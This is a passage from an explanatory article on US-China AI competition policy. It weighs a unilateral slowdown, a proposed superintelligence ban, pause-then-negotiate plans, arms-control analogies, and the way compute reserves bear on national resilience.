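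A unilateral slowdown fails if the decisive months come during it, or if China is closer than the tests suggest. If companies did manage to leave, Washington would lose its oversight of them as well as some of its lead. A government can reverse a short slowdown once it sees a rival catching up, so a mistake would probably set it back only by months. A permanent ban is riskier. The magazine Reason reported in November that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill in September 2026 to outlaw superintelligence and AI with certain "precursor" traits. The bill, which is not law, would also pause advanced AI development. Unless other countries adopted the same ban, Chinese labs would eventually reach the American limit and could pass it.

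Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an agreement. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. The plan assumes that Washington would recognise in time that negotiations had failed, but Chinese negotiators would have a reason to keep talking while their labs caught up.

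Supporters of agreed limits often look to the Cold War, as Ferguson does when he calls for a new détente based on AI arms control. RAND's repeated-game model implies that such agreements are most fragile when AGI seems close. If one side cheated, the other would fall behind as if it had slowed down alone, and might not find out until later. If companies could move to countries outside the agreement, Washington and Beijing would have to persuade or pressure those countries to join.

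Graylin argues for competing on the use of AI. He thinks sensible rules would help the United States do so, because public fear will otherwise slow AI's spread. Ferguson cites some evidence of such resistance: in 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American data-centre projects worth $156 billion. But if the race does have a finish line, a country with well-automated factories could still face a rival with superintelligence.

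Resilience, which means making networks, hospitals and armed forces harder to attack, is useful whichever course a government chooses, and having more compute helps. Suppose China puts half of its compute into research, and the United States, which has nine times as much in total, uses the same amount for research as China does. For every unit China has left to run AI defenders or workers, the United States would have 17. A country without its own chips or frontier developers has no such reserve, and would have to rely for its defence on open-weight models or on foreign companies that might cut it off.
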